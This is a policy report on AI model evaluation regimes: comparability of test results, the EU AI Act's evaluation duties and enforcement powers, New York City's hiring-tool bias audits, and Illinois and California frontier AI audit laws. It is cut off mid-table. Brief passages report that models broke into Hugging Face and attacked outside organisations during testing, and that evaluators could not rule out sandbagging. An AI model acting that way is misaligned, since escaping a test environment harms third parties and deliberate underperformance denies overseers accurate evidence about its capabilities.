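Suppose two institutes each test models A and B with what they believe is the same procedure. The first finds that A leaks data in 10% of runs and B in 20%. The second finds 16% and 26%. Their set-ups evidently differ, because the second institute's figures are 6 points higher for both models. But both find that B's rate is 10 points higher than A's, so a reader can trust the comparison even if neither institute's figures are right.

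If each institute had tested only one model, the first would have reported 10% for A and the second 26% for B. A reader would see a gap of 16 points but could not tell that 6 of them came from the testers. The worst outcome would be for the second institute to find 26% for A and 16% for B, because something in the set-ups would then be favouring one model over the other. To find the cause, the institutes would have to exchange transcripts and swap one component at a time, such as the scaffold, the language of the prompts or the judge.

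The five-step roadmap on the OECD's site, which gives its authors' views and not the organisation's, takes a broader approach. The first step is to balance standardisation with customisation for different languages, cultures and uses. The second is to test throughout a system's life, because a model may behave differently in the real world than in the laboratory. The third is to have qualified examiners and ways to explain results to the public without exposing trade secrets. The fourth is to fit tests to each company's role, since the developer of a model and a bank that builds a service on it need to check different things. The fifth is to write the tests through an open process that draws on industry, government, academia and civil society, and on existing work by institutes and standards bodies.

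Few people would object to any of this, partly because the roadmap doesn't settle difficult choices such as a common task, token budget or pass mark. The first step also contains a conflict, because every local adjustment makes a result harder to compare with one from elsewhere. Institutes could reduce the conflict by agreeing on a core set of tasks that all of them run in the same way, and reporting results from any local tasks separately.

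The article's best argument is that shared tests would save companies money. Countries could keep different laws, some compulsory and some voluntary, and still rely on the same tests, so a company would not have to repeat them in every market. For that to work, each government would have to trust the others' results and be able to see how they got them. British or Singaporean testers cannot repeat an NSA benchmark whose questions, threshold and token budget are all secret, so a company that passed it in the United States would have to be tested again in Britain.

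## The European Union's AI Act: a legal duty to evaluate

CAISI and AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The European Union's 2024 AI Act removes that choice for the most powerful models sold in the EU. Their developers must evaluate them. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has also been able to demand access and run its own tests.

### Which models the duty covers

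The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or images and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, 2026). It doesn't matter where the developer is based.

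The duty to evaluate applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the most advanced abilities and could spread widely enough to have a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. If 10,000 chips each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would reach that figure in about a month:

10^25 ÷ (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

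The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's detailed safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. In a statement that appears with the rules on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the training-compute threshold within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption, or measuring models' abilities directly. The threshold also ignores the computing power a model uses after training, which strongly affected AISI's cyber results.

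### From Article 55 to a test

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it doesn't name a protocol, benchmark or pass mark. Developers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Both duties took effect in August 2025.

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which nearly 1,000 participants helped to develop. The Code is voluntary. PPC Land reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to it and that Meta declined. Meta still has to obey Article 55, but it must find another way to show that it does.

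Companies that follow the Code's safety chapter must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, and decide by their own criteria whether the risk is acceptable. They then report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

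The tests must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test, which requires large enough samples, repeated runs and checks for contamination. External validity means that the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results using the same data and code under the same conditions.

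The Code also requires companies to try at least as hard to elicit a dangerous ability as the attackers in their scenarios would, and to give the model the tools customers are likely to give it. Testers should have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering help to find bugs and refusals that lower the score. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. METR had 15 days to test o3, a few months before the Code came out.

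Testers are also supposed to get "adequate" access, including, where appropriate, access to the model's internals, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so a company and an evaluator could disagree about almost any request. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three levels of access partly to fill this gap.

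The company's report, called a Model Report, must include every relevant result and explain the tasks, scoring and elicitation. It must also contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and receives the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. The company has to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. It can leave sensitive commercial information out of the summary.

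### The fight over outside evaluators

The evaluation clause in Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators. Whether the Code should require them before release was arguably the most contentious question in the drafting, according to *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), a position statement from the think tank Interface. Soder and Oueslati supported a requirement, despite growing opposition from industry. They argued that EU law already requires independent assessment of products such as syringes and boilers, and they compared a company testing its own model to a student grading their own exam. They also thought outside assessment would help small European firms, which build products on these models but have too little bargaining power to demand safety evidence from the developers.

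Companies worried about confidentiality. In May 2025, shortly before the Code was finished, *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that evaluators working with the Commission had been reviewing one another's assessments of leading models. This practice might add to those worries.

The comparison with boilers is imperfect because language models have no equivalent of the agreed pressure limit that an inspector can check a boiler against. An outside evaluator often has to invent the test. Soder and Oueslati see this as a reason to use outside evaluators, since a company with that much freedom over the method has many ways to get the answer it wants when it tests its own model.

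They proposed that a company should be exempt only if a four-week search turned up no qualified assessor. The final Code adopted something close to this and added another exception. Independent external evaluators must test the model for systemic risk unless:

1. the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has good reason to consider acceptable; or
2. the company cannot appoint qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

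To use the "similarly safe" exception, a company must show that its new model creates no materially different risk scenario from a reference model and scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must also be unaware of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. The reference model can be one that has been through the Code's full risk assessment or one that was on the market when the Code came out in July 2025.

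Small benchmarks can't establish that two models are equally capable. If both score about 60% on separate samples of 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their scores extends almost 10 points either way. Narrowing it to 2 points either way would take about 4,600 questions per model. The Code directs companies to allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error but doesn't specify how wide.

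A company that finds no evaluator must justify this in its Model Report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The Code sets no minimum fee, so a company could fail to find an evaluator partly because its offer was unattractive. It was also unclear for a long time who counted as qualified. The Code's criteria are expertise, good security and a promise of confidentiality, but in June 2026 the AI Office was still seeking experts for a workshop on evaluators' independence and qualifications, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

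The Code also offers a limited safe harbour for testing after release. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who act responsibly, and normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. Each company chooses its evaluators but must publish its selection criteria. Models that qualify as similarly safe are also exempt from these requirements.

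### When the Commission tests a model itself

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The regulation took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

The Commission first issues a formal decision specifying what access the company must provide, how and by when. That access can include the model's weights, its source code, the computers it runs on and everything that employees can see. The company may not impose technical limits that would seriously impede the test. The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do.

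If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open proceedings that may lead to a fine. It sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, as long as it has initial evidence of a breach.

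The Commission had published a draft in March. The Future of Life Institute responded in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). It supported the broad access, the logging rule and the emergency powers, and noted that METR, with only limited access to o3, had been unable to rule out sandbagging by the model. It also asked for changes, some of which the Commission made.

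| Issue | March draft | What the institute wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights, source code, hosting systems and employee-level access | Versions with and without safeguards | A similar, open-ended list that doesn't mention versions without safeguards |
| Experts' independence | Checks on ownership, staff and the past year's contracts | Public declarations of interest, dismissal for conflicts, and a year's wait before joining an AI company | Declarations of interest and a power to dismiss, but no waiting period |
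| Emergency measures | Only before proceedings open | At any stage, including for models already on sale | Only before proceedings open |
| Length of tests | No rule | Longer for complex or risky models | No rule |
| Publication | No duty to publish findings | A redacted summary of each evaluation | No duty to publish findings |

The institute wanted to let experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028, because so few other people are qualified, and to apply stricter independence rules after that.

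A Dutch business association, AI & Partners, objected to the draft from the companies' side. According to PPC Land, it complained that employee-level access differs from company to company and that a company had no way to contest the terms before complying. The final text requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is close to the wording the association wanted. The final text also raised the minimum time for replying to preliminary findings from 14 days to 21.

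The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Its investigation can restart that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

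### Would two companies' results be comparable?

Suppose two companies test their models for the same cyber risk. Company A imagines a lone criminal with little money, so it gives its model one attempt at each task, with 2.5 million tokens. Company B imagines a professional gang, so it allows ten attempts with 50 million tokens each. Both could comply with the Code, because each has matched its elicitation to its own scenario, but their scores would be impossible to compare.

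This problem is partly avoidable. In its rules on protecting models from theft, the Code says a company should expect outside attackers equivalent to roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If every company assumed these same attackers in its cyber tests, one large source of difference would disappear.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' practices with the Code's rules on elicitation. Anthropic, for instance, reported flexible token limits in its cyber tests and results from five attempts in some of its tests on weapons risks. A company that used a fixed limit and one attempt might have good reasons, but readers could not compare its results with Anthropic's.

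The "standardised protocols" in Article 55 would help, but they don't exist yet. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) explains that Europe's standards bodies have been working mainly on a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses of AI, and hoped to publish those standards by late 2026. The International Network, also called NAAIMES (2026), published guidance in July on running automated tests, but the guidance doesn't cover how evaluators should build them.

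Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have proposed an EU task force to write evaluation standards for general-purpose models. According to Christoph, the task force would aim for internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The Code already requires the first three but not portability, which is the most important for comparison. In Christoph's example, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could read a European evaluation and decide whether it meets local requirements without repeating the test.

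Christoph's own remedy is a common reporting form, which he wanted the AI Office to publish before enforcement began. Every company would state which version of the model it tested, what access the evaluators had, how they elicited the model's abilities, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. Companies could keep their own methods, and different methods might find different problems. In the cyber example, the form would show that Company B's model had ten attempts and Company A's had one, but not how Company A's model would have done with ten.

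Somebody would have to run the same test on both models to find out, and the Commission is in the best position to do it. It can demand access from every company, and it lists developing evaluation tools, methods and benchmarks among the AI Office's tasks. However, it has no duty to publish its findings, so officials could use a common test to compare models without customers seeing the results.

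### How much testing can the law demand?

EU law requires public bodies to act proportionately, which limits how much testing the Commission can demand. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, published in the journal *Science*, apply this principle to AI. Many of the researchers work at the AI Office or the Commission's Joint Research Centre, though they wrote in a personal capacity. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises their three tests:

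- **Suitability:** does the evaluation provide enough information about a specific risk?
- **Necessity:** could a less intrusive or less costly evaluation provide comparable information?
- **Balancing:** is the information worth the burden?

Suppose the Commission uses AISI's suite of 71 cyber tasks to test whether a model can do hacking that would take a skilled human more than eight hours. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would be unsuitable, because it would wrongly clear models that can do such hacking with a cap of 50 million.

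With the higher cap and five attempts at each task, the whole suite could use almost 18 billion tokens. But suppose only 30 of the tasks would take a human more than four hours, and the shorter ones provide almost no information about an eight-hour limit. Running just those 30 would use at most 7.5 billion tokens and provide nearly the same information, so requiring the whole suite would be unnecessary.

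At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the smaller test would cost at most $75,000. That is a modest expense for a large developer if the test could reveal a serious threat to other companies' networks. The balance might change if the developer also had to postpone a release for a month, since the delay could cost far more than the tokens.

The necessity test is easy to apply here because both versions draw on the same tasks. It would be much harder to say whether an automated suite and a month of work by human hackers provide "comparable" information. Mougán and colleagues want researchers to document how informative and how burdensome their evaluations are, so that regulators have better evidence for such choices. For now, a regulator would have to rely heavily on judgement, which a company could challenge in court.

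### Who would do the work?

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The experts who chaired the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. If 15 companies fall under the rules, the unit has about three people for each. By comparison, Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

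If it spent $464,000 per person, as AVERI plans to, a unit of 40 people would need about $19 million a year, and a unit of 100 would need about $46 million. The chairs thought hiring would be a problem even with more money. They urged the Commission to recruit faster, pay technical staff more and approach candidates directly, as AISI does.

The office's workload is also growing. Since late July it has been solely responsible for overseeing AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

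Outside experts could fill some of the gap. The European Commission has appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can send the AI Office formal alerts about risky models. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can appoint panel members directly as evaluators, choose others from a standing list, or award contracts under the EU's financial rules.

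The Commission may struggle to find skilled experts who are free of ties to the industry. When it appoints an expert, it has to consider any contracts that person has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the most experienced evaluators have worked with OpenAI or Anthropic. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, so the Commission will have to decide how much past work should disqualify an expert.

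### The first investigations

The Commission's new powers may soon get their first test. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

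*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent two companies formal requests for information after finding that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She didn't name the companies.

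On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a defence. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act does not cover models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

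The answer could depend on whether the models were already on sale, since the exclusion covers only what happens before that. The Code supports the Commission's position, because companies that sign it agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But a voluntary code can't extend a law to activities that the law excludes, so a court would have to decide the question based on the Act itself.

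The Act pushes companies to test powerful models with realistic tools and few safeguards, the conditions in which an escaped agent could do the most damage. Yet if the lawyers are right, the Commission could punish a company for testing too little before a release, but not for a test that harmed someone else.

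## New York City's hiring law: audits required, few published

The EU requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models but doesn't give them a common measure. New York City's Local Law 144 does, for a much narrower use of AI. It requires independent audits of software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, and every auditor has to calculate the same statistic. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

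### Who must do what

The law applies to tools that use AI or statistical methods to score, rank or sort applicants, but only if they "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three ways a tool can meet that test: the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. For example, an employer that gives a tool's score 60% of the weight in each decision would need an audit, but one that gives 50% to the same tool's score and 50% to an interview would not.

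An employer or employment agency may not use a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. Vendors have no duty to have their tools audited, although most employers lease tools from them. The city has power over employers within its borders, but not over software companies based elsewhere. A vendor may arrange an audit for its customers, but each employer must still make sure that one took place.

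*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, bars auditors who work for the employer or the vendor, helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either company. The company being audited can still choose and pay the auditor. The department enforces the law but doesn't approve auditors, whereas some later state proposals would license them.

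The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the date, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and results for each group. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to act if the audit shows a large disparity, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

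Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether each tool, applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500 (365 × $1,500).

### The impact ratio, and how pooling can hide a disparity

The required statistic is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Auditors calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

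American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

Two employers' data can give a misleading ratio when an auditor combines them:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio for men | Ratio for women |
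|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 120 of 400 (30%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 170 of 500 (34%) | 210 of 600 (35%) | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Employer A selects women at two-thirds the rate of men, yet in the pooled figures women have a slightly higher selection rate. This is because Employer B selects a larger share of its applicants, and half of the women applied there, compared with only a fifth of the men. That difference raises the women's pooled rate enough to hide the disparity at Employer A.

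The rules allow an employer to rely on an audit that pools several companies' data, as long as it gave the auditor its own data. An employer using a tool for the first time can rely on other companies' data without contributing any. The companies don't have to be hiring for the same type of job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which examined the effects of one vendor's recommendations across many employers, argues that auditors should analyse each position separately.

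Pooling does help when an employer has few applicants. If only ten women apply to a small company, one more selection raises their rate by 10 percentage points, so the company's own ratio means little. An auditor could publish the pooled result beside each employer's own figures, with a warning where the numbers are small.

For tools that give scores, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Employers often set a much higher cutoff. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit would report a ratio of 1. If the employer interviewed only the top 20 applicants, 15 of them men, the ratio for women at that stage would be 0.33.

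### What 155 students could find

*Null Compliance* reports a test of employers' compliance in which 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

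Researchers who checked 391 employers found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 had posted both. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, only 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sample came from a list of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs didn't influence decisions enough to count. Some may have posted an audit where the students didn't look. Others may have broken the law by never commissioning an audit or by keeping the results private. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases, because each employer decides whether the law covers it and doesn't have to explain why. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their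 emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

An employer with a bad audit result has good reason not to publish it. If it put the chance of receiving the maximum fine for a year-long violation at 1%, its expected fine would be about $5,500. Publishing a ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, could give applicants or federal officials evidence for a much more expensive discrimination case. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. Auditors also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below the threshold.

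The published reports looked much better than that, with only 9 of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. This is what one would expect if employers were withholding bad results, though it doesn't prove they were. The researchers also knew of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, but couldn't establish why.

### What the common metric achieved

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, by 11 auditing organisations. All the auditors had to report the same kind of statistic for the same groups, so the researchers could combine the results into one dataset.

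The dataset also shows that employers disclosed some bad results, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. That is compatible with the earlier count of 9 in 386, because an audit counts toward the 53% even if only one of its dozens of ratios is low.

But the auditors didn't all calculate the ratio in the same way. By definition it can't exceed 1, since the group with the highest rate is the benchmark. Yet in 54% of the audits at least one ratio did exceed 1, generally because auditors interpreted the rule differently when deciding which groups could serve as the benchmark.

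The data varied even more. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the rules allow when there are too few records. The city set no requirements for test data, and some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores tend to show little difference between groups, even if the real tool is biased.

Many real applicants had not stated their sex or race, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. In the earlier example, the ratio for women was 0.8. Suppose the tool also assessed 20 people whose sex was unknown. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, or 33%, and their ratio would fall to 0.67. If it selected all 20 women instead, their rate would be 50% and their ratio would rise to 1.

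Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, where every missing applicant belonged to the group in question, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers consider that case unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. That is still enough uncertainty that a published ratio slightly above 0.8 is not reassuring.

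The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's final rule (2023) lets auditors leave out of the results any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids unreliable ratios based on a few people, but it mostly removes Indigenous applicants. No other part of the law requires a check on how they fare.

Comparisons over time were also difficult because some employers or auditors replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, and many reports didn't identify the tool's version. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a yearly audit for as long as the employer uses the tool. In 62% of the audits, they couldn't tell which job the tool was for.

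*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave auditors to work out how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The vendor usually holds the software and training data, but the law makes the vendor's customer responsible for the audit. Auditors told interviewers that they often struggled to get the data they needed.

### What the state found when it checked the city

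In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, concluded that the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 helpline and repeated one of the department's reviews.

According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. They were writing for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

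The department had received very few complaints and had not checked whether its system was capturing them, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Misdirected calls can explain only part of the low number. The department's guidance asks people to include the tool's name and type in a complaint, but an applicant whose employer gave no notice would probably know neither.

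The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including some over the auditors' independence, the data and where the results were posted. The department had mostly not used its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help it assess tools.

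All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. Even the Comptroller's stricter review of them therefore provides no evidence about employers that published no audit.

It is unclear how far the department could go in pursuing those employers. *Null Compliance* says that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively or demand documents, but the Comptroller found that proactive enforcement was allowed. The department can read public websites without special powers, but it would probably need an employer's cooperation, or a way to compel it, to learn how much weight the employer gives to a score.

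### The city's response

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, because a department that waits for complaints and receives hardly any wouldn't see much evidence even if many employers were breaking the law.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to write clearer instructions for complaints, keep better records, seek help from the technology office and check whether employers renew their audits each year. It also promised to use interviews and demonstrations of tools in its investigations. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without them,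 or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found.

The department has since become more active overall. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) describes increased funding and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement. More staff would address the department's complaint about resources, but they would have to divide their time between hiring tools and the rest of its work. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) reported that the city was also developing a broader strategy for AI's effects on workers and consumers.

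Enforcement alone wouldn't widen the law's scope, which the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. There is some evidence of an effect, since *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. But avoiding the tools doesn't necessarily make hiring fairer, because the law requires no equivalent audit of human recruiters.

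Connecticut has drawn on New York's law but dropped its central requirement, the bias audit. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell people when an automated tool plays a substantial part in a decision about them. The Washington Legal Foundation notes that courts may consider an employer's own testing for bias in a discrimination case, which gives employers some reason to test. But without a required metric, their results could be even harder to compare than New York's.

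Researchers have proposed keeping the audit requirement and closing gaps in the law. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. Audits would follow a standard format and be kept in a public archive, so researchers would no longer need to search for them, as others have for hundreds of hours. Registration wouldn't reveal employers that had decided their tools were exempt, so *Null Compliance* proposes covering any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result.

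## Illinois, California and Congress: laws for private AI auditors

New York City tells every auditor which statistic to calculate, but it lets employers decide whether its law covers them. State laws on frontier AI apply to companies above a certain size, so a company has less room to claim it is exempt, but they don't set a common measure for auditors to use.

Illinois is the only state that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. California and New York rely mainly on safety plans that the companies publish. California has also started to regulate AI auditors, though it doesn't yet make anyone use them. Congress has produced only drafts.

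### Illinois: an audit every year

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The act will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

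The act's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

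Much of what an auditor checks a developer against comes from the developer itself. Each company must publish a safety framework and update it every year. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must address how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its systems from attack, governs itself, uses third-party evaluators, and handles the risks of using its own models internally. The company must also publish a report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

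Developers must send the Illinois emergency management agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They must also report critical safety incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Employees get protection from retaliation and confidential channels for raising concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These protections could help an auditor, since staff may know of breaches that don't appear in the documents.

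The act also sets rules for the auditor's access, and for reporting, retaining and publishing the results. These rules matter as much as the duty to hire an auditor. Someone who reads only the published framework can confirm that it has all the required parts. With the company's test records, the auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised, and by interviewing an engineer, the auditor might learn that it ran them after the launch instead of before. How much of this the public learns depends on how much the company can withhold.

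Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model's hacking skills before release, and to require a named executive's approval if the score passes a certain limit. An auditor could check this without prompting any model. The auditor would choose a model from the past year, find the test record and compare its date with the release date. The auditor would then check that the published score matches the record and, if the score passed the limit, look for the executive's approval.

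### Why two companies can pass and still not be comparable

Suppose two companies each measure how often their model gives correct help with tasks related to biological weapons. In its framework, Company A promises extra safeguards if the score reaches 20%, while Company B promises them at 50%. Both models score 35%, so A adds the safeguards and B doesn't. Both pass their audits because each kept its own promise.

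Now suppose A adds one of its safeguards a week late. A fails its audit and B still passes, so a customer who chose by audit results would pick B, although A's model is better protected. Even the two scores of 35% may not be comparable, because each company chose its own tasks, number of attempts and marking scheme.

Auditing a company against its own framework can also discourage ambitious promises. After a bad audit, a company can either improve its practices or promise less the next year, and promising less is easier. Publishing the frameworks limits this somewhat, because journalists and rivals can compare the old version with the new one.

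*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* distinguishes compliance audits from two kinds of assessment that involve the model itself. One is capability replication, in which an outsider checks that the developer's own evaluations are accurate and that it hasn't picked only the flattering ones. The other is adversarial testing of the developer's safeguards. The essay likens a compliance-only auditor to a detective who checks only that a suspect's alibi is internally consistent. The comparison is a little unfair to an auditor with good access, who can check the developer's claims against test records and witnesses' accounts. But even that auditor wouldn't know whether a more skilled tester would have got a much higher score.

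Replicating a company's results would make its figures more trustworthy, but not comparable with another company's. An auditor checking compliance has no reason to run a common test unless the law or the framework calls for it.

Annual audits are also slow for this industry. At the pace Frazier and Rozenshtein counted, developers would release about 24 models between audits. Many findings about particular models would concern ones the companies had already replaced. Findings about a company's habits, such as whether it tends to test late, should stay useful longer.

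### California and New York: publish the plan

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the model for much of the Illinois act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though they can comply by disclosing that none were.

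New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
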